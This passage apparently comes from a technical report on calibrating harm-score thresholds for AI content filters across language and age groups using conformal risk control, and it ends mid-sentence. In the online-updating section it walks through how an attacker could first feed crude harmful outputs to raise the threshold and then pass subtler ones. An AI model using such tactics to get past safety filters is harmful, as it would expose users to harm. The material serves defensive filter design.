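These counts include only harmful outputs, which are usually rare. If 1% of a group's outputs are harmful, finding 299 of them takes about 29,900 reviews of randomly chosen outputs on average, and nearly 33,000 for a 95% chance of finding that many. The sample promise for six languages used a panel of 15 speakers. If every panel member judged all 29,900 outputs, that would be 448,500 judgements per language. At the same 1% rate, finding 597 harmful examples for each of 20 groups would take about 1.2 million reviews, before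 multiplying by panel size.

A single reader could discard the obviously harmless outputs before the panel sees them. The operator can then send the panel a random sample of the discarded outputs to catch any subtle harm the reader missed.

The groups with the lowest rates of harmful output need the most reviews to certify. If only 0.1% of a group's outputs are harmful, the same guarantee takes ten times as many reviews, about 299,000, and prevents less harm. An operator might reasonably accept a looser limit on the miss rate for that group, unless attackers could move to it. Updating the threshold while the filter runs spreads the labelling over time, but users have to wait longer for an informative guarantee.

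### Looking where harm is likely

Reviewers find harmful outputs much faster if they start with those that have the highest harm scores. Suppose a group's log contains 100,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful. Of the 2,000 outputs that score 0.3 or more, 800 are harmful. The other 98,000 contain the remaining 200. Staff review all the high-scoring outputs and a random tenth of the rest. They find 820 harmful outputs in 11,800 reviews, compared with about 118 if they had chosen the same number of outputs at random.

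Only 20 of those 820 (2%) score below 0.3, although such outputs make up 20% of all harmful outputs. If the operator calibrates on the 820 as they are, a 5% limit allows 40 misses, which puts the threshold above 0.3. The filter then misses all 200 low-scoring harmful outputs and about 20 others, a true miss rate of 22%. The sample was not exchangeable with future harmful outputs because staff were ten times as likely to review an output if it scored highly.

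Counting each low-scoring example ten times corrects the balance if staff chose those outputs at random and recorded the sampling rate. The simple counting argument doesn't apply to weighted examples, so the operator also needs a weighted conformal method or a confidence bound designed for such samples.

Even with the right weights, the gain is small. The correct threshold lies below 0.3, where the operator has only 20 examples, and the 800 high-scoring examples hardly help to set it. The standard error of the estimated miss rate at that threshold is about two percentage points, roughly the same as from 11,800 random reviews.

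A second model can help more if it makes different mistakes from the filter. Suppose a judge model flags 90% of harmful outputs, whatever the filter's score, and 0.5% of harmless ones. Staff review the roughly 1,400 flagged outputs and a random tenth of the others, for a total of about 11,300 reviews. The standard error falls to about 0.7 points. If the judge and the filter miss the same harmful outputs, most of this gain disappears.

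### Translated and synthetic examples

An operator with 2,000 harmful English outputs could machine-translate them into Ewe in an afternoon. A threshold set on these translations would be precise only for translated English harm. If the filter was trained on machine translations, it might score translated text higher than native text, which would make the threshold too high for what Ewe speakers write. The translations would also lack threats and slurs particular to Ewe.

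Adding more translations would not solve this. When calibration data come from a different source than the test data, the usual bound on the miss rate gains a term for the distance between their distributions. *CRC-Screen* (2026) measures a version of this distance for a filter that looks for hazardous orders of synthetic DNA. It left out one biological family at a time from the calibration data and found distances between calibration and test scores of 0.19 to 0.44, on a scale from 0 to 1. These were much larger than the $1/(n+1)$ term, the only part of the bound that more examples reduce.

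Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, offer a way to use such data without trusting them. For a content filter, the operator would calculate three thresholds:

1. one from the real examples alone, at the target level $\alpha$;
2. one from the real examples alone, at a looser level $\alpha + \varepsilon$;
3. one from the real and synthetic examples together, at $\alpha$.

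The operator then deploys the median of the three thresholds. The average miss rate stays at or below $\alpha + \varepsilon$ however bad the synthetic data are, because the deployed threshold is never higher than the second one.

With the 15 real examples in language C, and both $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ at 5%, the first threshold blocks everything and the second is the lowest of the 15 scores. The synthetic data determine where the final threshold falls between them. The guarantee is a miss rate of at most 10%, which the operator could have promised from the 15 real examples alone, but good synthetic data can bring the actual miss rate closer to 5% and make it vary less between calibrations.

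Bashari and colleagues tested the new method on predictions of protein structure, using ten real proteins and 1,000 synthetic ones. Ten examples are fewer than the minimum for a 5% limit, so the ordinary method withheld every part of every prediction. With $\varepsilon$ at 5%, the new method withheld 85.6% of one protein's structure, and its error was about 7%. In another test, synthetic pictures of Siberian huskies looked convincing, but calibrating on them alone gave an error rate of about 40% against a 5% target. Judging synthetic examples by eye is therefore a poor way to decide whether to rely on them.

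### Machine labels with a few human ones

Another way to save on human labelling is to let a model label a large number of real outputs and use a small human-labelled sample to correct it. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the average loss according to machine labels on $N$ outputs. They then add the average difference between human and machine losses on $n$ other outputs. The result is right on average however bad the machine labels are. Its variance is

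$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{machine}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{difference}}}{n},$$

where the first $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the machine-labelled loss and the second is the variance of the difference. When $N$ is large, only the second term matters. Machine labels then help if the difference varies less than the human-labelled loss does.

Rare harm makes that hard to achieve. In the log of 100,000 outputs, a filter that just meets a 5% limit passes 50 harmful ones. A judge that wrongly flags only 0.5% of harmless outputs would flag about 495 of them, and the filter would pass nearly all of those. If the operator wanted to estimate how many harmful outputs pass, the correction would have about ten times the variance of an estimate from the human labels alone, so the operator would do better to ignore the judge's labels. The same judge was useful for choosing which outputs people should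 read, because people then removed its false alarms.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, deal with the judge's errors explicitly. They use human labels to estimate the share of true failures that the judge flags (TPR) and the share of acceptable outputs that it flags by mistake (FPR). A limit $\alpha$ on the true failure rate becomes a limit on the rate of flags,

$$\alpha' = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\alpha,$$

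minus a margin for the uncertainty in both estimates. They prove that this gives a more powerful test than human labels alone only if the judge is good enough. In one comparison, with 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a 25% limit, every practical method did worse than an ideal version that knew the judge's error rates in advance.

A content filter needs a much stricter limit. Suppose the operator wants to show that under 1% of passed outputs are harmful, using a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. The judge would flag 5.85% of passed outputs if exactly 1% were harmful and 5% if none were. An FPR estimated from human labels on 1,000 harmless outputs has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, nearly as large as that 0.85-point difference. Once a margin for this error is subtracted, even a filter that passed no harmful outputs would usually fail the test.

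*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes separate corrections for different parts of the data, because estimates can be biased when a judge's accuracy varies between them. A judge that works well in English may miss harm in Ewe, so an operator can't use English error rates to correct the judge's Ewe labels. Every language still needs some human labels, including enough harmful examples to estimate how many the judge misses.

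### When a group's own threshold is worth having

Separate calibration replaces one kind of error with another. A pooled threshold based on plenty of data is stable, but a group's miss rate may differ from the target by some fixed amount $b$. A threshold based on the group's own $n$ examples is about right on average but varies from one calibration to another, with a variance of roughly $\alpha(1-\alpha)/n$. If we compare the two by their mean squared distance from the target, the group's own threshold is better when

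$$n > \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{b^2}.$$

At a 5% limit, the break-even point is 53 harmful examples if the pooled threshold is off by 3 percentage points, and 475 if it is off by 1 point. When 1% of outputs are harmful, finding that many means reviewing about 5,300 or 47,500 randomly chosen outputs, respectively. For an error of 10 points, the formula gives five examples, so the minimum of 19 applies instead.

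This is only a rough guide, since squared distance gives a 2% miss rate the same penalty as an 8% one. An operator worried mainly about missed harm might keep a pooled threshold that is too strict for a group and replace one that is too lenient. The operator also has to know $b$, which is hard to estimate from the group's own examples near the break-even point. With 53 examples, the standard error of a measured miss rate around 5% is about 3 points, as large as the error the operator is trying to detect.

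## Handling groups that are too small or overlap

Language C has 15 harmful examples, four fewer than it needs to guarantee a 5% limit on its own miss rate. If the operator can't find more, it has to combine C's data with data from other groups. Groups can also overlap. An output for a Hindi-speaking teenager belongs to both a language group and an age group, which may need different thresholds. Most solutions to these problems either apply the guarantee to a larger group than the one that needs it or rely on assumptions that the operator can't fully check.

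### Merging small groups

The simplest remedy is to merge C with another language before calibration, perhaps a related one. If C is merged with B, the guarantee covers only the average over both languages. C supplies 7% of their harmful examples, so its own miss rate could reach 72% while the combined rate stays at 5%. Merging C with languages of similar size protects it better. If ten languages with 15 examples each share a threshold, none can have a miss rate above 50%. That is still a weak guarantee, and C's miss rate will be low only if its harmful outputs score like those of the other languages.

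An operator with many groups can choose partners by their scores. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, developed a way to do this for image classifiers that return a set of possible labels. They wanted the set to include the true label at least 90% of the time for every kind of object. On the image collection ImageNet, a single threshold achieved 89.8% overall, but only 50.8% for water jugs. Their method has three steps:

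1. Split the labelled examples at random into two parts.
2. In the first part, describe each group by a few percentiles of its scores, and cluster the groups whose percentiles are similar.
3. In the second part, pool the examples in each cluster and set one threshold per cluster.

Because the clustering and the thresholds use different examples, each cluster gets an exact average guarantee. The guarantee for a single group is weaker. Its error rate is at most $\alpha + \varepsilon$ if the score distributions of any two groups in the cluster differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every possible cut-off. The operator has to estimate $\varepsilon$, which is hard for small groups. A standard 95% confidence band around a group's score distribution extends 35 percentage points either way with 15 examples, and about 10 with 200.

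Clustering also doesn't help the smallest groups. At a 5% target, any group with fewer than 19 examples in the first part, such as C, goes into a leftover category, which uses the threshold for everybody and has no guarantee of its own.

For groups of moderate size, the results are better. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with one common type of score, Ding and colleagues measured how far each class's coverage was from 90% on average, and how many labels the classifier returned:

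| Threshold | 10 examples per class | 20 examples per class | 75 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for all classes | 5.2 points, 1.9 labels | 5.2 points, 1.9 labels | 5.2 points, 1.9 labels |
| One per class | 7.7 points, 354 labels | 5.4 points, 23 labels | 2.8 points, 4.2 labels |
| One per cluster | 4.9 points, 2.5 labels | 3.9 points, 2.7 labels | 2.8 points, 2.7 labels |

A classifier that returns hundreds of labels is like a filter that blocks nearly everything. Ding and colleagues suggest a single threshold for all groups when most have fewer than 10 examples, a shared threshold for each cluster of groups when most have around 20 to 75, and a separate threshold for each group once even the rarest has about 100. These figures are for a 10% target. A 5% target probably needs about twice as many examples, because the share of examples beyond the threshold is half as large.

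An existing hierarchy, such as language families, is an alternative to clustering. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) concludes that clustering by score is better for conformal prediction, while a hierarchy gives more insight into the underlying process. For filters, related languages may not have similar scores, because a guard model's weaknesses depend on its training data as well as on the language.

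### Falling back along a tree

Many groups are nested: a dialect belongs to a language, and the language to the whole user base. When a dialect has too few examples, the operator can fall back on a threshold for the language. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested a version of this called HG-CRC. They studied question answering and did not test it on harmful content. A model answers a multiple-choice question if its uncertainty is low enough and otherwise abstains. The aim is an error rate of at most 10% among answered questions, with 95% confidence for all groups in the tree at once. The method works as follows:

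1. Divide the permitted 5% chance of failure equally among the groups in the tree.
2. Starting with the smallest groups, try 100 thresholds for each. Keep the most lenient one whose Clopper–Pearson bound on the error rate is within 10%. If none passes, the group gets no threshold.
3. Remove the questions that these thresholds would answer, and calibrate the next larger group on the rest.
4. In use, try the threshold of the smallest group that contains the question. If that group has no threshold, or the question fails it, try the next larger group. Abstain if the question fails at every level.

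Step 3 is necessary because the larger group's threshold applies only to leftover questions, which tend to be harder. But thresholds computed from the same data determine which questions are left over, so those questions may not be exchangeable with new ones. Salem and colleagues offer two versions. The split version avoids this problem by using separate data for each level of the tree. The in-sample version reuses all the data and adds a term to its bound for the chance that one more calibration example would change a decision. That chance averaged under 1% but reached 34% in the worst case. The main experiments use the in-sample version. In a direct comparison, the split version answered 0.6 to 5.5 percentage points fewer questions.

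The main test used ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions. Salem and colleagues split the questions into calibration and test halves 500 times. The data had no subject labels, so they divided the questions into three difficulty groups based on the model's uncertainty.

| Model | Questions answered, single threshold | Questions answered, HG-CRC | Trials over the 10% limit, single threshold | Trials over the 10% limit, HG-CRC |
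|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 3.0% |

Zero failures in 500 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%. The tradeoff was a drop in participation of 37 percentage points for Qwen and 22 for Llama.

The single threshold did much worse when the mix of questions changed. Salem and colleagues calibrated on equal thirds of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a set in which half were hard. The overall error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials for Qwen, 32% for Llama and 15% for Gemma. Separate thresholds for the three difficulty levels, with no tree, reduced those shares to 0%, 0% and 11%. The experiment therefore supports separate thresholds, but it doesn't show that a tree adds anything.

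Much of HG-CRC's advantage also comes from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues tuned a single threshold to answer the same share of questions, it protected the worst-off group about as well as HG-CRC in five of six comparisons. This tuning required already knowing how many questions HG-CRC had answered, so the tree is still useful for finding a safe setting automatically.

On the harder MMLU-Pro benchmark, Qwen and Gemma got more than 56% of questions wrong and abstained on almost every question. Llama answered 2.7% of questions with HG-CRC, compared with 9.1% with a single threshold, and its worst group still exceeded the limit by 1.4 points.

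Changing the prompt can invalidate the thresholds too. When the researchers asked Qwen to reason step by step but kept its old single threshold, the error rate rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. Recalibration brought it down to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%. The same prompt change lowered the error rate for Llama and Gemma. A filter's operator should expect to recalibrate after rewriting a guard model's instructions, since it is hard to predict whether errors will rise or fall.

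### Who the tree protects

HG-CRC's guarantee applies separately to the questions answered at each level, so a group whose questions are answered at several levels can exceed the error limit overall. Suppose a dialect's own threshold accepts 50 questions with a 5% error rate, and the language's threshold accepts another 50 from that dialect with a 30% error rate. The language level can still meet its 10% limit if the other questions answered there have few enough errors, but the dialect's total error rate is 17.5%.

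Second chances are even less suitable for a content filter. If a dialect's threshold misses 5% of harmful outputs, and the language's threshold then misses 5% of the remaining 95%, the total miss rate is 9.75%. A filter should apply one threshold to each output, either the group's own or a shared one. The operator should calibrate the shared threshold only on the groups that will use it. If B has its own threshold, a fallback calibrated on B and C together has a guarantee for the average over both groups, even though it handles only outputs from C.

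The proof also has a gap. Step 2 chooses among 100 thresholds, but the correction in step 1 accounts only for the number of groups. That would be enough for a miss rate, which never falls as the threshold becomes more lenient. But the error rate among answered questions can fall, because a more lenient threshold adds right answers as well as wrong ones. A bad threshold can therefore pass by chance even when stricter ones fail, and having 100 candidates makes this more likely. Salem and colleagues call the selection rule monotone in their proof, but they don't show that this holds for the error rate.

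The experiments don't show whether the gap matters. The single threshold exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of trials on ARC, about twice the permitted 5%. Noise in the test half is a more likely cause than the small calibration set, which Salem and colleagues blame, because the Clopper–Pearson bound is valid at any sample size. A threshold that only just passes has a calibration error rate about 1.64 standard errors below the limit, and the difference between the error rates of the two halves has a standard deviation of about 1.41 standard errors. So even with a sound procedure, the measured test error would exceed the limit in roughly 12% of trials.

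One fix is to divide the failure probability by the number of thresholds as well as the number of groups. With five groups and 100 thresholds, this raises the smallest error-free sample that can pass from 44 answered questions to 88. Another is to test thresholds from strict to lenient, starting at a point chosen in advance, and stop at the first failure. This method needs no division by the number of thresholds, because it goes wrong only if the first bad threshold passes.

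### Groups that overlap

Suppose an operator wants a 5% limit on the miss rate for each of six languages, two age bands and three products. Splitting the data into every combination makes 36 cells, many with very few examples. Using 11 overlapping groups instead leaves far more examples in each, but the guarantee is weaker. The miss rate could be within 5% for Hindi speakers and for teenagers but as high as 50% for Hindi-speaking teenagers, if they account for a tenth of the harmful outputs in each group.

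Miss-rate limits for overlapping groups also do not guarantee the same limit overall, as Aldirawi and Guo point out. Suppose two groups have 100 harmful outputs each and share 80 of them, so there are 120 in total. If the filter misses five outputs in each group, none of them shared, both groups have a miss rate of 5%, but the overall rate is 10 out of 120, or 8.3%. Adding a group that contains everyone fixes this.

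The simplest method is to calibrate a threshold for each group and apply the strictest one to any output that belongs to several. If the threshold is 0.40 for Hindi and 0.25 for teenagers, the filter applies 0.25 to a Hindi-speaking teenager's output. Every listed group keeps its exact average guarantee, because lowering a threshold never creates a miss. The drawback is over-blocking, which can be severe if one group is below the minimum size. The filter then blocks everything in that group, including outputs that also belong to well-studied groups.

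Aldirawi and Guo analyse a more general version of the strictest-threshold rule, for systems that return a set of possible answers. Each group produces its own set, and the system returns their union. For a filter, this means blocking an output if any of its groups would block it. In one simulation, three yes/no labels defined the groups, and the target was a 10% error rate with 100 calibration examples. A single threshold had a 12.1% error rate in a rare group. Splitting the data into eight cells reduced this to 0.5%, but the system returned an average of 6.3 out of eight possible answers. The union had a 6.2% error rate and returned 4.6 answers on average.

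Their second method, direct calibration, measures the loss of the final answer set and uses one threshold for every group, set by the most demanding group. This can help when a nearly right answer gets partial credit, because an answer that one group adds may reduce another group's loss. In a simulation with such a loss, direct calibration made the answer sets 17% smaller, or 27% smaller with offsets learned for different answers.

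On the eye images from their disease-grading study, however, the sets were 8% larger, because the severe group required a strict threshold that then applied to all patients. In the test that left the severe group below its minimum size, direct calibration returned nearly all five grades for every patient, while the union averaged 3.8. A filter has little to gain from the direct method, because it either blocks an output or passes it, which leaves no nearly right answers for the method to use.

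### Fitting thresholds to group membership

The strictest-threshold rule uses only one of an output's groups at a time. A regression can combine them by giving each group an adjustment to a common threshold:

$$t(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_g \beta_g\,\mathbf{1}\{x \in g\}.$$

The indicator is 1 if output $x$ belongs to group $g$ and 0 otherwise. If the common threshold is 0.40 and the adjustments are −0.10 for Hindi and +0.05 for teenagers, the threshold for a Hindi-speaking teenager is 0.40 − 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.35.

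The operator fits the adjustments on harmful examples with an asymmetric penalty, known as the pinball loss. For a 5% target, an example that scores below its threshold costs 0.95 times the distance, and one that scores above costs 0.05 times the distance. At the best fit, a small change in a group's adjustment can't reduce the total penalty, so

$$0.95 \times \text{misses in } g = 0.05 \times \text{catches in } g.$$

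This holds when the filter misses 5% of the group's harmful examples. The same is true of every group in the list, whether or not they overlap, apart from a few examples that lie exactly on their thresholds.

A 5% miss rate on the examples used for fitting doesn't guarantee 5% on new ones. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, solve this by including the new example in the regression with a hypothetical score. The fit then treats the new example and the calibration examples the same way, and exchangeability gives an average guarantee for each group. With a small random adjustment, each group's error rate equals the target exactly. The guarantee also holds when the mix of groups changes, and the method can use smooth functions of an output's features instead of a list of groups. But the system has to solve a new regression for every output.

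In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) extend this to text from language models. They remove doubtful claims from an answer until some loss is acceptably low. The loss must never rise as more claims are removed, and it must be zero for an empty answer. They mention toxic content as a possible loss, but their experiments are about factual errors.

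In one experiment, Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo write biographies of 8,516 people and aimed for at most three false claims per biography, with 90% probability. With a single threshold, error rates varied with the popularity of the person's Wikipedia page. Using regression to set the threshold brought every popularity group close to the target by keeping more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones. They also let the promised probability vary. For an answer about the shingles vaccine, they had to remove almost all the text to reach 90% confidence, but could keep nearly all of it at 63%. A filter's operator could similarly publish a looser miss-rate limit for a group in which a 5% limit would block too much.

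In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) ran a harder test of overlap, using 8,541 biographies and 77 groups, each defined by one or two attributes such as the subject's sex. Ordinary conformal methods came very close to their targets overall, but the average error across groups was up to 10 percentage points in some settings. Adding group membership to a regression reduced these errors. So did a patching method that repeatedly finds the group with the largest error, weighted by its size, and resets the threshold for its members. Both methods helped with the two language models tested, although Liu and Wu saw much larger gains from using group information to correct confidence scores.

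Refitting for every output may be too slow for a busy filter. Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, fit the regression once and use it for all new examples. They named the method after Wassily Kandinsky, who painted overlapping circles, in contrast to Mondrian's separate rectangles. Its guarantee is approximate. With confidence $1-\delta$, the error rate in group $g$ differs from the target by at most

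$$\frac{1}{p_g}\left(C\sqrt{\frac{K}{n}} + \frac{K}{n} + \max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

where $p_g$ is the group's share of the $n$ examples, $K$ is the number of groups and $C$ is an unspecified constant. Suppose a group makes up a tenth of 2,215 harmful examples. For a 5% target and 90% confidence, the last term alone comes to 55 percentage points, so at this size the bound is useless. Actual errors are usually much smaller than such bounds, but Aldirawi and Guo found in simulations that the fitted thresholds exceeded their targets when data were scarce.

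An operator can use Aldirawi and Guo's union method to restore an exact average guarantee for every listed group, however poor the regression is. They fit the regression on one part of the data, subtract the fitted thresholds from the scores in the other part, and apply conformal risk control to each group's adjusted scores. For an output in several groups, they use the strictest of those groups' results. Adding the regression may not be worth the trouble, though, because it increased the average number of answers from 4.6 to about 6 in the simulation with 100 examples.

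### Groups that the filter has to infer

The groups an output belongs to may be unknown when it is filtered. If the filter uses a single predicted language or dialect for each output, the guarantee covers only the predicted groups. The Ewe outputs that a detector misclassified as English, for example, would count as English.

Bairaktari and colleagues use probabilities instead of a single guess. In the regression, they replace the indicator for group $g$ with $\Phi_g(x)$, the probability that an example with features $x$ belongs to $g$. An output that is 70% likely to be in a dialect gets 70% of the dialect's adjustment. In the ideal case, the fitted thresholds satisfy

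$$E\big[\Phi_g(x)\,(\mathbf{1}\{\text{miss}\} - \alpha)\big] = 0.$$

If the probabilities are correct and are based on everything that affects the score, the left side equals the group's true share multiplied by the difference between its true miss rate and $\alpha$. The group's true miss rate must therefore be $\alpha$, even though the filter has no access to actual group membership.

The theory assumes that the operator knows these probabilities. In practice, someone has to estimate them from examples whose group membership is recorded, and the estimates have to be accurate for harmful outputs in particular. A dialect model trained on everyday conversation may make mistakes on abusive text, as Halevy and colleagues found.

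Bairaktari and colleagues tested the method on CivilComments, a collection of comments on online articles. Eight demographic attributes and two labels, toxic and non-toxic, define 16 overlapping groups. The attributes describe the people a comment mentions, not its author. The base classifier was DistilBERT, a small language model. The regression estimated group membership from the classifier's output and the label. The researchers reshuffled the calibration and test data 100 times and measured how far each group's error rate was from the target on average.

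The regression had the smallest average distance from the target with more than about 500 calibration examples per group. With 250 per group, a simpler method did better. It pooled all the demographic groups and used one threshold for toxic comments and another for non-toxic ones. Additional data didn't improve the simpler method, whereas the regression kept getting closer to the target. For a filter calibrated only on harmful outputs, the simpler method amounts to one threshold for everyone.

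Groups averaged 4,000 examples, but the regression's advantage was clearest in those with more than 2,000. The measure also counts errors above and below the target equally, so the average could look good even if one group had too many misses. The results are encouraging for toxicity filters, but people wrote these comments, and a filter may score AI output differently.

### Choosing a method

For a 5% limit on the miss rate, the choice of method depends mainly on whether the groups overlap and how many harmful examples each has. The figures for clustering and regression are rough because they come from experiments on other tasks.

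| Groups | Harmful examples in each | Method | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 19 or more (59 for 95% confidence) | A threshold for each group | Each group |
| Separate, with dozens of groups | About 40 to 150 | Clustering by score | The average over each cluster, and single groups only as far as their scores match |
| Separate or nested | Fewer than 19 | One threshold shared by a fixed list of small groups | The average over the groups that share it |
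| Overlapping | 19 or more | The strictest threshold that applies | Each listed group, but not their intersections |
| Overlapping, with many groups | About 500 or more | Regression on group membership | Each listed group approximately, or exactly after a separate correction |
| Inferred | About 500 or more | Regression on membership probabilities | The true groups approximately, if the probabilities are accurate |
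| Any, with no comparable group to share with | Fewer than 19 | Block everything in the group, or collect more examples | Each group, but the filter is unusable there until it has more examples |

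## Updating thresholds while the filter runs

A threshold from a fixed calibration set keeps its guarantee only while new harmful outputs come from the same source as the old ones. The operator can instead keep adjusting the threshold after the filter goes live, using reviewers' verdicts on its outputs. Over a long stream of harmful outputs, the miss rate is then guaranteed to approach the target level, even if users, prompts and attacks change. But the guarantee doesn't cover any particular week, small groups take a long time to get near the target, and the guarantee fails if nobody finds the misses.

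### Tighten after a miss, loosen after a catch

Let $t_i$ be the threshold when the $i$-th harmful output arrives, and let $m_i$ be 1 if the filter misses that output and 0 if it catches it. Once reviewers have confirmed the harm, the operator sets

$$t_{i+1} = t_i + \eta\,(\alpha - m_i),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. With a 5% limit and a step of 0.01, a miss lowers the threshold by 0.0095 and a catch raises it by 0.0005. It takes 19 catches to undo one miss, so the threshold holds steady only where the filter misses about one harmful output in 20. Harmless outputs leave it unchanged.

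Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced this kind of rule in 2021 for predictions that are either right or wrong. *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (Feldman, Ringel and colleagues, 2022) extended it to any bounded loss, including the false negative rate, so it also works with severity scores. Later papers call it adaptive risk control (ARC).

The proof of the long-run bound needs only addition. Over $T$ harmful outputs, the intermediate thresholds cancel, and rearranging what remains gives

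$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} m_i - \alpha = \frac{t_1 - t_{T+1}}{\eta T}.$$

The left side is the gap between the actual miss rate and the limit. The right side shrinks as $T$ grows, provided the threshold stays bounded. If harm scores run from 0 to 1, a threshold below 0 makes the filter block everything, so it catches the next harmful output and the threshold rises. A threshold above 1 makes the filter pass everything, so it misses the next harmful output and the threshold falls. The threshold therefore never gets more than one step outside the range. This argument holds wherever the outputs come from, even if an attacker chooses them.

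Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, prove the bound for a version that moves a level instead of the threshold itself. For a filter, the level would be roughly the share of past harmful outputs that the threshold would have missed. It starts at $\alpha$ and moves by the same rule. The gap is then at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)+\eta}{\eta T},$$

which is $96/T$ for a 5% limit and a step of 0.01. After 10,000 harmful outputs the gap is under one percentage point. For a group with 200 of them it can be 48 points, and if the group produces 200 a year, the bound takes 48 years to fall to one point.

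The formula gives the same bound for too many misses as for too few. For too many, the same calculation actually gives a much smaller bound, because the level starts only 0.05 above zero and the filter blocks everything once the level is negative. The miss rate can exceed the target by at most $6/T$, or 3 points after 200 harmful outputs. The small group's miss rate therefore can't exceed 8% then, but its users may have periods when the filter blocks everything, and six misses in a row are enough to start one.

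An operator who moves the threshold directly gets less protection. From a starting threshold of 0.5, the excess can reach $51/T$, or about 26 percentage points after 200 harmful outputs. A step of 0.1 would cut this to 3 points, but each miss would then lower the threshold by almost a tenth of the scale.

### What a long-run average allows

A filter could meet a 5% long-run limit on its miss rate by passing everything a random 5% of the time and blocking everything otherwise. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) calls the equivalent trick for prediction sets "cheating". ARC isn't designed to do this, but its guarantee wouldn't rule it out.

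A more realistic problem is a run of misses that the filter later offsets by over-blocking. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a new jailbreak produces harmful outputs that score 0.2. The filter misses 32 in a row before the threshold drops below 0.2. The threshold then takes 608 catches to climb back to 0.5, and during that time the filter blocks harmless outputs that it would normally pass. The miss rate over all 640 harmful outputs is exactly 5%, although the first 32 reached users and the later over-blocking didn't undo that.

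An attacker can also reverse the order. If the threshold starts at 0.4, the attacker could first produce 1,000 crude harmful outputs that score 0.95. The filter catches them all, and the threshold rises to 0.9. The attacker then switches to subtler outputs that score 0.5, and the first 43 of these get through. The miss rate over the whole episode is 4.1%, within the limit.

Opoku and Banahene give an exact formula for such stretches. Over any $K$ consecutive harmful outputs, the miss rate exceeds the limit by the amount the level falls, divided by $K\eta$. With a step of 0.01, a 25% miss rate over 100 harmful outputs requires the level to fall by 0.2. It can fall that far only after a long run of catches has raised it, so operators should be wary of a filter that has recently missed unusually few harmful outputs.

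Setting a floor for the threshold keeps the filter from ever blocking everything, but it breaks the proof, because a miss at the floor can't push the threshold any lower. Lai and Raskutti (2026) keep their level between 0 and 1 in *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* and show that the sum then gains a correction term for every update cut short at the boundary. The long-run miss rate stays within the limit only if the corrections at the strict end become negligible. An operator who sets a floor therefore has to check how often the filter misses harm at its strictest setting.

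### Separate streams or a threshold that varies with the input

With one threshold for all groups, ARC controls only the average miss rate over the whole stream. To protect each group, the operator can run a separate copy of ARC for each one, a method called Mondrian ARC. Each group then has its own long-run guarantee, but $T$ counts only that group's harmful outputs. For language C, which has 15 harmful outputs, the $6/T$ bound allows the miss rate to exceed the target by up to 40 percentage points.

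Zecchin and Simeone (2024), in *Localized Adaptive Risk Control*, try to avoid this by letting similar inputs learn from each other. Their method, L-ARC, replaces the single threshold with a function of the input $x$. With the signs reversed to suit a filter, the threshold is $t_i(x) = c_i + f_i(x)$, a shared part plus a local adjustment, and the updates are

$$c_{i+1} = c_i + \eta_i(\alpha - L_i),$$

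$$f_{i+1}(x) = (1-\lambda\eta_i)\,f_i(x) + \eta_i(\alpha - L_i)\,k(X_i, x).$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on input $X_i$, which for a filter is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The kernel $k$ measures how similar two inputs are, and $\lambda$ makes old local adjustments fade. The paper mostly uses

$$k(x,x') = \kappa \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{l}\right),$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the local adjustment and $l$ how far it spreads. In practice, $x$ is a list of numbers that describes the input.

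Suppose $\kappa$ and $l$ are both 1, the step is 0.01 and the filter misses an output. The threshold falls by 0.019 for an identical output, by 0.013 for one at distance 1, and by little more than the 0.0095 shared by all outputs for one at distance 2. A miss on Moroccan Arabic would mainly tighten the filter for similar text, without anyone having to define Moroccan Arabic as a group.

### Two theorems and their error terms

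The first theorem covers independent examples from one unchanging source. Take any non-negative weighting $w$ that the kernel can express and that emphasises some kinds of input. In the long run, L-ARC's averaged threshold function has a weighted loss of at most

$$\alpha + \kappa B\,\frac{\|f_w\|}{E[w(X)]},$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\|f_w\|$ grows as the weighting becomes larger and more sharply peaked. A constant weighting has no peak, so the extra term vanishes and only the marginal guarantee remains. A weighting that picks out a rare kind of input has a small average $E[w(X)]$, which enlarges the error. Rare groups thus get the weakest promise, as they do with other methods. With a smooth kernel such as this one, a group with a sharp boundary, such as "outputs the detector labels as Ewe", also fits the theorem only approximately.

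The second theorem covers any sequence at all, with steps that shrink as $\eta_1/\sqrt{i}$. The average loss over the stream differs from $\alpha$ by at most

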